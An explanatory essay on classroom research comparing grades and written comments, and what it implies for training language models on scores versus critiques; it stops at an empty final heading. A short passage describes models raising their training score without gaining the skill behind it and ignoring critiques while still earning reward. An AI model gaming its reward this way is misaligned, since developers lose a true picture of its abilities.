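# Written comments versus grades in human learning, and what they imply for training AI models

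## What is being compared: grades and comments, scores and critiques

Teachers respond to student work with grades, written comments, or both, and education researchers have run experiments since the 1950s on how each affects students' later work. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can similarly train a model on numerical scores for its outputs or on written criticism of them. Some AI researchers have applied ideas about classroom feedback to this training. Whether the classroom findings also hold for models depends on why grades and comments affected students as they did.

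Suppose a fifteen-year-old hands in a history essay on the causes of the First World War. The teacher can write "6 out of 10", or leave off the grade and write, "You list four causes but never explain how any of them led to war. Choose the one you think mattered most and set out the steps in between."

A model's answer can also receive a score or a critique. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's reply to a user who wanted a chapter for a travel guide. The reply begins, "Morocco is an amazing country with amazing food and amazing culture." It describes the smells and street cries of the markets well, then returns to generalities about nice people and good weather. A second model, acting as a judge, might rate the reply 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. When acting as what the paper calls a coach, the second model instead advises using varied, specific descriptions in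 place of repeated superlatives and supporting general claims with details a reader can picture.

Many quite different essays deserve a 6, and so do many quite different travel chapters.

### The terms

A grade, called a "mark" in British sources, is a number or letter that rates a piece of work. A normative grade rates a student relative to classmates, so it can fall if the rest of the class improves while the student's work stays the same.

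A comment is a teacher's written remark on the strengths or weaknesses of a piece of work, or on how to improve it. *Students tell us what good written feedback looks like* analysed 780 comments on 51 student essays and literature reviews. Over half concerned writing skills, about a third concerned the subject, and around a tenth were praise. In the second-year essays, nearly half the comments only pointed out a mistake or an omission. Few offered advice the student could use in a future assignment.

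Researchers usually report the results of feedback experiments as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores. In symbols, d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where M₁ and M₂ are the averages and s is the standard deviation, pooled across both groups. If a class that received comments averages 6.5 on its next essay, a class that received grades averages 6.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d = 0.5. (Some studies report g, which is d with a correction for small samples.)

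Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education and found an average effect size of 0.55. With an effect of that size, about 70% of scores in the feedback groups are above the comparison groups' average. Excluding 35 extreme values lowered the average effect to 0.48. But 17% of the effects were negative, so the positive average doesn't guarantee that any particular kind of feedback helps.

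In model training, the counterparts of grades and comments are scalar rewards and critiques. A scalar reward, or score, is a single number that a person, a program or another model assigns to an output during training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a grader returns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that similar attempts become more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the result as gradual improvement over many such rounds.

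A critique is written feedback on a model's output, from a person, a program or another model. An error message from a failed software test counts as one.

The same act of grading often produces both a score and a critique. In the experiments of *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 wrote detailed reasoning about the merits of a short story and then gave it a score out of 100. The scores were somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across independent gradings of the same task. Standard reinforcement learning uses the score and discards the reasoning.

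### The inference from students to models

The argument under examination is short. Comments teach students better than grades do, so critiques should train models better than scores.

*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies from elementary and secondary schools. Students who received grades had lower achievement and poorer motivation than those who received comments. Compared with no feedback, grades raised achievement but lowered motivation.

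Guskey (2019), an education researcher, reports that writers and consultants tell teachers "No grades, comments only!" They usually cite a 1988 study by the psychologist Ruth Butler, which few of them appear to have read. Butler's grades were normative (based on how students compared with one another), as Guskey points out in a later article in Kappan, a magazine for educators, but many grades are not.

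Most AI researchers who favour critiques don't base their case on classrooms. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that reducing a critique to a single number loses information. For example, a critique that calls a response redundant but correct and one that calls a response compact but full of typos could both become a reward of 0.8. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, and add that people mainly teach and correct one another in language.

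The closest link to education research is *Let Me Teach You* (2023), in which Borges, Tandon and colleagues use educational theories of feedback to build a framework for giving feedback to language models. They acknowledge that the framework rests only on theory so far, and say that any parts that fail in testing may show where models differ from human learners.

The engineering case for critiques could therefore be right even if the classroom evidence, though sound, did not apply to models. To find out whether it applies, one has to ask how a comment or a grade affects a student.

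### Four routes by which feedback acts

Feedback most obviously helps by giving students information. The student with the history essay has learned that a list of causes falls short of an explanation. Wisniewski and colleagues sorted studies by how much information the feedback contained. Rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, typically "right" or "wrong" with the correct answer, averaged 0.46, and feedback that also helped students monitor their own learning averaged 0.99. The last figure comes from only 42 effects, and the comparison is across different studies with different students, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

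Ye and colleagues roughly estimate how much information each kind of message to a model can hold. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. A score from 1 to 10 can hold at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 150,000 can hold up to 1,024 × 17.2, or roughly 17,600 bits. They warn that these figures are upper limits on capacity and do not measure useful guidance.

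One of the paper's experiments limited the coach to nine stock remarks, such as an instruction to improve factual accuracy, or no remark at all. Ten possible messages can carry at most 3.3 bits, the same as a score. A small model that began at 64.8 on the paper's writing test reached 66.3 with stock remarks, 67.7 with scores and 68.6 with the coach's full guidance. The training method also differed between scores and remarks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the message from the effect of the method. Still, counting bits would not have predicted that scores would beat stock remarks.

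Feedback also directs attention. The psychologists Kluger and DeNisi (1996), whose work Borges and colleagues draw on, argued that it can turn a learner towards the details of how to do a task, the task as a whole, or processes above the level of the task. A student who finds a 6 next to two sentences of advice may compare the 6 with a neighbour's 7 and never read the advice. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025), in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, designed a school study around this worry. Every student received comments throughout, but grades were displayed only part of the time.

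A model trained only on scores receives no written advice that a score could distract from. If its input includes both a score and a critique, the score might change how the model uses the critique, but we can't tell from a study of teenagers whether it does.

Feedback can also affect motivation, meaning how much the student wants to work. In a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page, which Guskey recounts in Kappan, some students received a score and a letter grade, while others also received a stock phrase, which for an F was "Let's raise this grade!" The students who received the phrase did better on the next test. The phrase contains almost no information about the work, so encouragement is a more likely explanation than information.

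Ordinary reinforcement learning has no step where this could happen. The training program draws the next attempt whether the last one scored 1 or 10, and the weights change by whatever amount the algorithm computes. Borges and colleagues leave motivation and emotion out of their framework because they judge that these do not currently apply to language models, though they did not test this. Encouraging words in a prompt might still alter what a model writes, since models learn from human text, but showing this would take experiments on models.

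Feedback can change what the learner is trying to maximise. Grades affect decisions such as university entry, so a student who needs a high average has a reason to pick the easier question or memorise a prepared answer. These are forms of gaming, which means raising the measured result without gaining the skill behind it. Comments give the student no total to raise, although a student can still write to please the teacher.

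This incentive route is, if anything, stronger in models. A student may care about history and not about the 6, but in reinforcement learning the score sets the direction of every change, because the algorithm adjusts the weights to maximize the expected score, regardless of how the model earns it. Ye and colleagues saw signs of this drawback when training on scores produced larger gains on the training prompts, but training on the coach's guidance produced larger gains on new ones.

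They call reinforcement learning "reward-seeking" and their own method "distribution-matching". Their method moves the model towards the answers that a copy of it would give if the copy could see the guidance, rather than training it to maximize a reward. A biased feedback model can mislead training with either method.

A finding about students carries over to models only if its cause also exists in a model. If comments beat grades in some school because low grades discouraged the weakest students, the result would matter to teachers there, but a developer would learn nothing from it about critiques. If instead the whole advantage came from what the comments explained, critiques should help a model less without the explanation. On the project page for *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song and colleagues report that training went clearly worse when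 they replaced full critiques with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct.

In classroom comparisons, a teacher who replaces a grade with a comment usually changes the information, the focus of attention, the encouragement and the stakes all at once. An overall effect size cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Feedback in the prompt and feedback through training

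A student who reads a comment may use it both to fix the draft and to write a better essay next time. For a model, fixing a draft and getting better at later ones are separate events.

Feedback in the prompt is text that the model reads while it works on a task. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4." The model can revise its answer straight away, but its weights don't change, so the correction is not there for the next user with the same problem. *Text2Grad* (2025) criticizes such methods because the model has to rediscover each correction every time. Developers can save useful remarks and add them to later prompts, but a mistaken remark saved this way is also carried forward.

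Feedback used in training changes the model's weights, so it affects every later conversation. A judgement that response A beats response B because A handles an unusual case can become a training example. The text of the judgement doesn't have to be present when someone uses the model.

Shute (2007) defines formative feedback as information communicated to the learner to modify the learner's thinking or behaviour. A scalar reward modifies a model's behaviour without communicating anything to it, and the model may have nothing to read at any stage. This is one reason to be careful when comparing a score to a grade.

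Many systems use feedback both to revise an attempt and to train the model. Tayal and colleagues describe a coding agent that tries to fix a bug, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Its weights do not change while it does this. Later its developers collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them.

A model can get better at using feedback in its prompt without getting much better at answering when it has none. Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model that attempted a task, received a critique and revised its answer. This improved the revisions but hardly improved the first attempts. Most users want a good answer the first time and have no critic, so Song and colleagues had to add training methods aimed at the first attempt.

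Some students fix every fault a teacher points out in an essay, then repeat them all in the next one. A classroom study that measures only revised drafts therefore doesn't show whether students do better on their next piece of work, which is what Page measured.

### The decision and the checks that follow it

A developer can train a model on scores, critiques, or both. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses both. In its experiments, models trained on scores still failed some questions in all four attempts. When the prompt included critiques of their failed answers, the models corrected some of those answers, even when the critique indicated only whether the answer was right.

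The choice between a score and a critique depends partly on the task. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, one bit is enough to record whether it is right. A travel chapter can be accurate but dull, so judging it takes more than one bit. Even in mathematics, though, a bit that records a failure does not explain it, and Song and colleagues found gains from critiques in both mathematics and creative writing.

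Whatever the choice, the developer needs to check after training whether the gains appear on new tasks or only on the ones that the grader scored, and whether first attempts improved with no critique in the prompt. The developer can also replace the critiques with empty text to see if anything changes, because a model can raise its reward while ignoring them. Other abilities need testing too. After each pass through the data, one variant of Ye and colleagues' method updated the copy of the model that reads the coach's guidance. This raised the model's writing score from 80.0 to 80.7, but its accuracy on a separate test of following instructions fell from 83.1% to 74.9%.

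## Reading the original experiments on comments and grades

Ruth Butler, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published three experiments on feedback within three years. The last, from 1988, is the study that teachers hear cited for "comments only". In each experiment, Israeli children worked on puzzles in three sessions, getting feedback on their first two sets of answers before doing the final set. Comments produced the best results every time. The findings on grades were less consistent, and the usual summary of the 1988 study leaves out its most surprising numbers.

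### Comments, grades or nothing

Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, studied 261 sixth-graders in nine classes. Three classes received written comments on their answers, three received grades, and three got their booklets back without feedback.

In each session the children spent five minutes on a word puzzle, making words from the letters of a longer word, and five on a test of divergent thinking, coming up with uses for an object. Divergent thinking means producing many different ideas where there is no single right answer. The middle session had slightly different puzzles to reduce boredom, so the useful comparison is between the first and third sessions, which a pilot study had found equally difficult.

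Before every session the experimenters read out the criteria for success, which were the number and length of the words and the number, variety and originality of the ideas. A comment was one sentence that named a strength and a weakness by those criteria, such as "You wrote many short words, but not many long ones." Grades ran from 30 to 100 and followed a normal curve within each class. The second and third sessions took place on the same day, two days after the first. Before the third session, the experimenters told the children that they would not evaluate or return the work.

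All three groups began with 38.7 to 40.0 points on the word puzzle. In the third session the comments group averaged 55.5, the grades group 52.6 and the group without feedback 29.5. On the uses test the groups began at 24 to 25 points, and the comments group finished at 32.6, the grades group at 17.1 and the group without feedback at 15.1. Grades did about as well as comments on the word puzzle but hardly better than no feedback on the uses test. The effect size for comments over grades, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, was about 0.13 on the word puzzle and 1.5 on the uses test. The second figure is nearly three times the average effect of feedback in Wisniewski and colleagues' meta-analysis.

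Butler and Nisan had predicted this split. Earlier research on rewards suggested that outside incentives can help with quick, countable work and hurt work that needs invention.

The pupils' questionnaire answers showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, pupils who received comments rated the tasks 6.3 for interest, compared with 5.3 after grades and 5.0 after no feedback. When asked what had most influenced their effort, 27% of graded pupils chose the wish to avoid a poor result, compared with 9% of those who got comments. Most graded pupils (79%) would have preferred comments. But nearly half of the pupils who got no feedback would have liked a grade, and none wanted to continue without feedback.

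Something in the paper's report of the word scores is wrong. A short word earns at least two points and a long one at least five, so the comments group's word counts should add up to at least 67.9 points, but the published score is 55.5. The same calculation gives at least 65.1 for the grades group and 40.9 for the group without feedback, so the pattern holds even if the exact scores are wrong.

### Praise, and where feedback directs attention

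Butler explained the results with a distinction from the psychologist John Nicholls. Task-involving feedback directs a pupil's attention to what has gone well in the work so far and what could be better. Ego-involving feedback directs it to the pupil's ability and rank, so the pupil works to look clever or to avoid looking stupid.

Praise can be as much about the pupil as a grade is, even though it is given in words. Butler (1987), in *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation*, tested this on 200 fifth- and sixth-graders, who did only divergent-thinking tasks and received comments, grades, standardised praise or nothing. Interest and performance were highest after comments, among both high and low achievers. Pupils who had received grades or praise were the most likely to explain their effort and results in terms of ability and comparison with others. The British education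 researcher Dylan Wiliam writes in *Feedback and Grading* (2013), a handout for teachers, that performance after praise was about the same as after grades or no feedback.

So encouragement alone is a poor explanation for why Butler's comments worked. This seems to conflict with Page's 1958 experiment, in which stock phrases of encouragement raised scores on the next test. But Page added the phrases to grades on real class tests, while Butler gave praise without grades, on puzzles that didn't count toward students' class marks. Either difference could help explain why the results differ.

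### The 1988 experiment

In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) dropped the no-feedback group and added the combination that many teachers use, a grade with a comment. Twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes from four schools took part, with four classes in each feedback condition. All the children did the puzzles, but Butler analysed results for only 132 of them. In each condition, 22 came from the top quarter of their class by report-card grades and 22 from the bottom quarter.

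The children now had ten minutes for each puzzle. In the first and third sessions, the word puzzle had five rings of letters, and the children had to form words from the centre outwards. A word of two or three letters earned one point and a longer one earned two. On the uses test, children earned credit for the number, variety and elaboration of their ideas, and double credit for ideas that no more than one child in ten had thought of.

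Every comment on the word puzzle began by saying that the child had found quite a few correct words, then suggested one improvement: more short words, more long words, or simply more words. Comments on the uses test had the same structure. Grades ranged from 40 to 99 on a normal curve, and the experimenters told the children that a grade showed how they had done relative to their classmates. The third session came three hours after the second, and the experimenters again told the children that nobody would evaluate their work.

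These are the average scores in the first and third sessions. The percentages are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| | Comments | Grades | Grades and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle, high achievers | 18.8 to 24.3 (+29%) | 19.6 to 16.5 (−16%) | 19.6 to 11.8 (−40%) |
| Word puzzle, low achievers | 10.1 to 13.5 (+33%) | 9.9 to 8.6 (−13%) | 9.6 to 5.8 (−40%) |
| Uses test, high achievers | 19.4 to 25.0 (+29%) | 19.7 to 14.9 (−24%) | 18.7 to 15.0 (−20%) |
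| Uses test, low achievers | 10.3 to 14.3 (+39%) | 10.3 to 8.5 (−18%) | 10.1 to 9.2 (−9%) |

Children who got only a comment improved by about a third, while those who got a grade, with or without a comment, did worse than they had before the feedback. On the word puzzle, children who got both a grade and a comment did worst. On the uses test, the two graded groups did not differ significantly.

Interest moved in the same direction. It rose slightly after comments, from 6.0 to 6.5 out of 7. It fell from 6.3 to 4.4 after grades alone and from 6.3 to 4.9 after grades and comments together.

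In the second session, when the children still expected more feedback of the same kind, high achievers who had received grades scored 25.0 on the word puzzle, almost the same as the 25.4 of those who had received comments. Among low achievers, the grades group was already behind, at 12.5 against 17.9. Three hours later, with no further grade to come, high achievers in the grades group dropped to 16.5, while those in the comments group scored 24.3. Butler concluded that pupils who work for their standing among others lose interest when they are no longer compared.

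Grades harmed high achievers too, although Guskey's Kappan article, otherwise more careful than most accounts, says they harmed only pupils in the bottom quarter of the class. That claim is right about interest, and roughly right about the word puzzle, for as long as the pupils expected another grade. By the third session, interest among high achievers in the grades group had fallen from 6.4 to 4.5, as large a drop as among low achievers. On the uses test, the gap had already appeared in the second session, when high achievers who got grades scored 16.1 points and those who got comments scored 25.6.

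### How "no gain" replaced a fall

Most teachers learn about the experiment from a shorter account. In his handout, Wiliam lists "no gain" for scores and "30% gain" for comments, then asks the audience to guess what happened to pupils who received both. MESHGuides' *Assessment*, an online guide for teachers, gives the same two results for marks and comments. In *Feedback is the best nourishment*, a 2002 article for the British teachers' magazine Tes, Wiliam and Paul Black wrote that "giving marks and comments together produces no improvement."

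The 30% is a fair summary of the comments group. "No gain" is too kind to the other two. The missing falls were in an earlier account by the same pair: Black and Wiliam (1998), in *Assessment and Classroom Learning*, a widely cited review, reported that scores declined after grades and declined significantly after grades with comments. (It also gave the sample as 48 pupils instead of 132.)

The full figures suggest that graded children did worse than they had earlier, which is more worrying than the missed opportunity a reader might infer from the short version. But they don't establish that the grades were to blame, because the 1988 experiment had no group without feedback. In Butler and Nisan's experiment, the scores of children without feedback fell by 26% on the word puzzle and 38% on the uses test, while those of graded children fell by 32% on the uses test. Perhaps scores on such a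 test simply fall by the third round of puzzles, and comments prevent that.

The word puzzle results are harder to explain, because graded pupils improved by 32% in 1986 but got about 15% worse in 1988. Butler does not explain this reversal when discussing the later study. In that study the puzzle was different, the sessions were twice as long, and the analysis left out average pupils. In 1986 the experimenters said only that each child had been given a grade, although they had fitted the grades to a curve. In 1988 they also said explicitly that the grade compared the child with the rest of the class. If that statement caused the decline, the result is evidence about public ranking more than about numerical grades, but neither study included a group that could test this.

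Two psychology undergraduates ran the sessions during school hours, and nobody taught the children anything. The short version also wrongly sets the experiment in a classroom where someone is teaching. MESHGuides describes gains in attainment between two lessons, and Wiliam's handout mentions the same teaching, teachers and classwork for all groups. One sentence about long words can't have enlarged a child's vocabulary in two days. Presumably the children changed how hard they tried and what they tried for.

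### What happened to a comment beside a grade

Two further results from 1988 come closer to explaining why the groups diverged. Both concern whether the children used what they had been told.

Among children who received only comments, 87% of those advised to find more short words did so by the third session, while 27% found more long words. Of those advised to find more long words, 92% did so, while 42% found more short ones. The children followed the advice they were given rather than just improving at everything.

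When a grade came with the same comments, the link between advice and improvement almost disappeared. Only 35% of the children advised to find more long words found more of them, and 25% of those advised to find more short words also found more long ones. The results of the uses test followed the same pattern.

Butler considered two simple explanations for the success of comments alone. The children may have just followed instructions, or, since the advice usually concerned a child's weakest point, that point may have had the most room to improve anyway. If either were the reason, children who received a grade along with comments should have improved just as much, but they didn't.

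That is a good argument, though the groups were small. Each condition had 44 children and three possible pieces of advice for each task, so a typical percentage is based on about 15 children, and one child shifts it by nearly 7 points. The graded children had also largely stopped doing well at anything, so they may have read the advice carefully and still not improved on the advised point because they had given up.

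At the end of the experiment, Butler asked the children to write down the feedback on their second uses test. Among children who had received only a comment, 95% remembered at least part of it. Among those who had also received a grade, only 45% remembered any of the comment, although the question asked for both and nearly all remembered the grade. The children had looked at this feedback at the start of the same session, before two ten-minute puzzles. Forgetting a single sentence so soon suggests that many of them had barely read it, which makes attention a more likely part of the explanation. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because children who ignored a comment should have performed like children who never received one, but they did worse on the word puzzle.

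### More short words, fewer long ones

Pupils can change how they earn points without changing their total score. In the second session of the 1988 experiment, grades and comments led to similar overall scores on the word puzzle, but Butler reports that the graded children wrote more short words and fewer long ones. In the uses test, grades also lowered the number of ideas less than their variety and originality. Butler thought the pupils were looking for the easiest way to a reward, and that even able pupils chose quantity over quality.

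The 1988 paper gives no word counts, but Butler and Nisan's paper does. In their third session, graded pupils averaged 17.8 short words and 5.9 long ones, while pupils who received comments averaged 17.0 and 6.8. The difference in long words was statistically significant but was less than one word per child.

The pupils who received no feedback complicate Butler's interpretation. Between the first session and the third, they went from 9.8 short words to 13.9, and from 5.0 long words to 2.6. They moved away from long words more than the grades group did, even though they had no grades to chase. Losing interest can also lead pupils to write more short words. A better test of grade-chasing would be to change what the grade rewards, for example by giving four points instead of two for a long word, and see whether graded pupils change their word choices to earn more points.

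### How much the design can support

In both papers with full results, whole classes were assigned to a kind of feedback, but the analysis treats pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Children in one class share a teacher, a mood and that morning's events. With four classes per condition, one restless class could lower its condition's average.

The 1988 analysis used 132 children, about 11 per class. If a fifth of the variation in scores lay between classes, statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.2 = 3, so the 132 children would provide about as much information as 44 independent ones.

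The usual test statistic, F, compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For the third word puzzle, the published averages and standard deviations give an F of about 41 for comments against the two other conditions. Dividing this by 3 gives about 14, still well above the 5 or so needed for significance with only twelve classes. For grades alone against grades with comments, F is about 6, and the same division reduces it to about 2, which could easily be chance. The advantage of comments is therefore fairly secure, but it is not well established that grades with comments work worse than grades alone, and later experiments on giving both are a better guide to that question.

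The paper reports a much larger F for the first of these comparisons, 98.7, which can't be right. With three groups, no single comparison can have an F more than twice the overall one, which the paper gives as 29.6. The paper also says that low achievers who received comments beat high achievers in the other conditions on the final uses test, but its table shows them slightly behind, at 14.3 against 14.9 and 15.0. Neither error changes which group came first, but both are reasons to quote the averages and not the statistics.

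Butler and Nisan argued that the information in the comments could not explain their results, because the comments contained nothing beyond the criteria that every pupil had heard. They added that pupils who received comments elaborated their ideas more, even though elaboration was not in the instructions or the comments. The comments group's elaboration score rose from 2.1 to 3.5, while the grades group's fell from 2.3 to 1.0.

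The second point is stronger. Each comment told the pupil which criteria they had not met, and this was new information. For example, a child listing uses for an object can't know whether the rest of the class has thought of the same ones.

The comments were also more consistently positive than the grades. In 1988, every comment began with something the pupil had done well, whereas grades reflected performance, so low achievers mostly got low ones. Butler acknowledged that this makes it hard to separate the effect of a pupil's general confidence from the effect of having just done badly. The 1986 comments were blunter about weaknesses and still worked, so a kind tone was probably not all that mattered.

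No group received a grade for meeting a fixed standard or a comment that ranked the pupil. Guskey suggests that a remark such as "This is one of the poorest papers in the class" might have done as much harm as a low grade, and Butler's own theory implies the same.

The setting also limits what the experiments can show. Butler and Nisan pointed out that their tasks were interesting to begin with and that every pupil could succeed to some extent, neither of which is true of much schoolwork. Black and Wiliam said that the 1988 experiment lacked "ecological validity", meaning resemblance to ordinary conditions, because the tasks were not part of the curriculum and the pupils' usual teachers did not run them. The experiment ended within days, so we can't tell from it whether pupils get used to grades or tire of comments. It also left out the middle half of each class, who might have reacted less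 strongly because a grade is neither a triumph nor a humiliation for them.

### The argument with Ryan and Deci

Butler also used the experiments to challenge a rival theory, cognitive evaluation theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that the effect of a reward or a remark depends on whether it feels controlling. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) distinguish events that support a person's freedom to choose from events that press them towards a particular outcome. According to the theory, pressure lowers intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something for its own interest, while positive information about one's competence can sustain it.

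Butler and Nisan had explained their 1986 results partly by describing grades as pressure. By 1988 Butler thought this explanation fell short. If grades worked by controlling pupils, they should have reduced interest among high achievers straight away, not only once the grades stopped. Bad grades should also have done more harm than good ones to the end, but in the third session strong and weak pupils were equally uninterested. And the comments, which told children what to try next, seemed at least as controlling as a phrase of praise that Ryan had earlier found undermined interest.

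In *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, Ryan and Deci (1989) replied to Butler's 1987 study, the one that included praise. They called its data very interesting but objected that Butler had overlooked relevant research, misdescribed their theory and drawn conclusions that the experiment did not necessarily justify.

They had some grounds for the complaint about their theory. Plant and Ryan (1985), in *Intrinsic motivation and the effects of self‐consciousness, self‐awareness, and ego‐involvement*, had already used cognitive evaluation theory to predict that ego-involvement would lower intrinsic motivation, and found that it did. In their view, people anxious to prove themselves put pressure on themselves, which works much like outside pressure. If so, a drop in interest after ego-involving feedback fits both theories and isn't evidence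 for one over the other.

In *On the Psychological Meaning of Information About Competence*, Butler (1989) replied that Ryan and Deci put too much weight on whether people feel free, and that their approach had trouble explaining how different goals and ways of striving for competence affect interest. But Butler also proposed working towards a theory that would combine the two approaches.

An experiment could separate the effects of pressure and comparison by varying them independently. Some pupils would get a ranking they were free to ignore, and others would get a comment on their work that they were ordered to act on. In Butler's studies, the ranking always came from the people running the session, and the comment was always phrased as a suggestion.

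## Checking the result against later classroom studies

Butler's children spent a few hours on puzzles that didn't count towards anything. Schools grade and comment for years on work that does count, so Butler's result needs checking against real courses and tests. Later classroom studies solidly support giving good comments, but they give much less support to taking grades away.

### Comments added to a grade

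Ellis Page ran his 1958 experiment in the classes of 74 secondary school teachers. Each teacher graded an ordinary test as usual, then randomly divided the papers into three groups. One group received a score and a letter grade, the second also received a stock phrase such as "Let's raise this grade!", and the third received whatever comment the teacher thought fitting. Both groups with comments did better on the next test than the group without. Guskey writes in his Kappan article that the personal comments worked best, but Mapel (1970), in *The Influence of the Instructor's Written Comments upon Student Test Performance*, reports that Page found no significant difference between personal and stock comments.

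Every student in Page's experiment got a grade, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a comment to a grade. It can't show that comments work better than grades.

The effect was also hard to repeat. Mapel tried in 54 college classes with 2,640 students of biology, business and psychology. Instructors wrote encouraging comments, either stock or personal, on one or two tests, and some students received none. No group with comments did significantly better than the group without. The only significant differences were among business students, where two groups with stock comments did better than one of the groups with personal comments.

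In 1976, Stewart and White reviewed 12 attempts to replicate Page and found little agreement with the original result. Krampen (1987), in *Differential Effects of Teacher Comments*, quotes their conclusions. They saw no strong evidence that any kind of comment keeps working over a long period or when teachers use it more than once. Where comments did help, they were encouraging and personal. (Guskey cites the same review as confirming Page, which is hard to square with these quotations.)

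Krampen thought earlier researchers had lumped together very different kinds of comments, and separated them in an experiment with 385 students, averaging nearly 14 years old, in 13 mathematics classes around Trier, Germany. All the students kept getting grades. For the first half of the school year, one group of teachers also wrote comments comparing each student with classmates, such as "In comparison with the other pupils, your achievement is very bad." A second group commented on the mathematics, noting, for instance, that the formula was right but the calculation was wrong. A third compared students with their own earlier work, and a fourth wrote no comments. In the second half of the year, none of the teachers wrote comments.

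German grades run from 1, the best, to 6, so a lower number is better. These are the average mathematics grades.

| Type of comment | Before | After half a year of comments | Half a year after they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with classmates | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| About the mathematics | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Compared with own earlier work | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

When the comments stopped, students whose teachers had compared their work with their own earlier work were ahead of students who had received no comments, with an effect size of about 0.5 (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). By the end of the year, the groups no longer differed significantly. The first group also had lower test anxiety, and that difference lasted longer.

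Comments that compared students with their classmates lowered weak students' grades and had little effect on the others or helped them slightly. Guskey's guess that a harsh ranking in words could hurt as much as a low grade looks reasonable.

More surprisingly, the most successful comments contained almost nothing about mathematics. Telling students that they had improved on their own past work helped more than telling them which step had gone wrong. Among students who received comments on the mathematics, the average grade first worsened from 3.5 on the first exam to 3.8 on the second, then improved to 3.2 on the third (lower grades are better).

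All these gains are uncertain because the teachers who wrote the comments also graded the exams. A teacher who has spent months looking for signs of progress may start to grade a little more generously, and may stop doing so when the comments stop. Krampen chose mathematics partly because its grades are more objective than those in other subjects, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

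### What the pooled studies add

A direct test of comments against grades requires students who receive comments and no grade. The meta-analysis by Koenka and colleagues pooled studies of this kind and found that achievement and motivation were both higher with comments than with grades. Some of the effects on motivation were statistically significant but quite small.

Butler's experiments are the kind of study this synthesis set out to combine, so anyone citing both would need to check how much of the pooled average comes from Butler before treating them as separate confirmations. Page, Mapel and Krampen can't provide more comparisons with ungraded students, because all their students had grades. The synthesis also couldn't determine whether it matters that grades rank students against each other, which is the main doubt about applying Butler's result to ordinary grading.

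In an earlier experiment, *Grade Expectations* (2015), Alison Koenka assigned 13 mathematics and science classes at a girls' school (161 students) to receive grades, comments, both or neither on a test that counted. Students who got comments reported more intrinsic motivation after receiving them than while waiting for them, whether or not they also got a grade. But students who got only comments also became more eager to outdo others, as did those who got no feedback. Butler's theory that comments turn attention away from rank would not predict this. The experiment measured motivation around a single test, so it can't show whether anyone learned more.

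Broader syntheses cover every kind of feedback. *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi's short 1998 account of their 1996 meta-analysis, reports 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not. The average effect was 0.38, but feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons. If the effects follow a bell curve, an average of 0.38 with a third of cases below zero implies a standard deviation of nearly 0.9, so effects of −0.5 and +1.2 would both be ordinary. Some of that spread is noise from small studies.

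On average, feedback worked equally well whether it reported success or failure. Praise and destructive criticism both made feedback less effective, which Kluger and DeNisi attributed to attention moving from the task to the self. They also found that feedback helped more on simple or familiar tasks, and remarked that it is least helpful to the people who probably need it most.

Many of those comparisons came from workplaces and laboratories. Wisniewski and colleagues looked only at education and found negative effects about half as often. Several of their breakdowns suggest that even their average of 0.48 is somewhat high. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while those that only compared students before and after feedback averaged 0.63. Effects from journal articles averaged 0.49 and those from dissertations 0.36, probably because journals are less likely to print disappointing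 results. The average effect on motivation was 0.33, and about a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative. Most of those negative effects came from rewards or punishments that carried no information.

A comment such as "your second paragraph has no evidence" would probably count only as corrective feedback, which averaged 0.46, and not as the most informative kind, which averaged 0.99. A grade fits only loosely among the rewards and punishments, which averaged 0.24. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is therefore not an estimate of how much more comments help than grades do.

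A separate synthesis supports the general pattern. *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), from Clearing House Unterricht, a German service that reviews research for teachers, tabulates results from a 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues of feedback in digital learning. Saying only whether an answer was right had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for giving the correct answer and 0.69 for explaining it. Here, though, feedback about how students manage their own learning had a smaller effect than explanation, at 0.52. Each figure rests on 7 to 14 studies. It seems well supported that explaining an answer helps more than only marking it right or wrong, but the exact ranking of the three more detailed kinds of feedback seems less well supported.

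### A school that stopped giving marks

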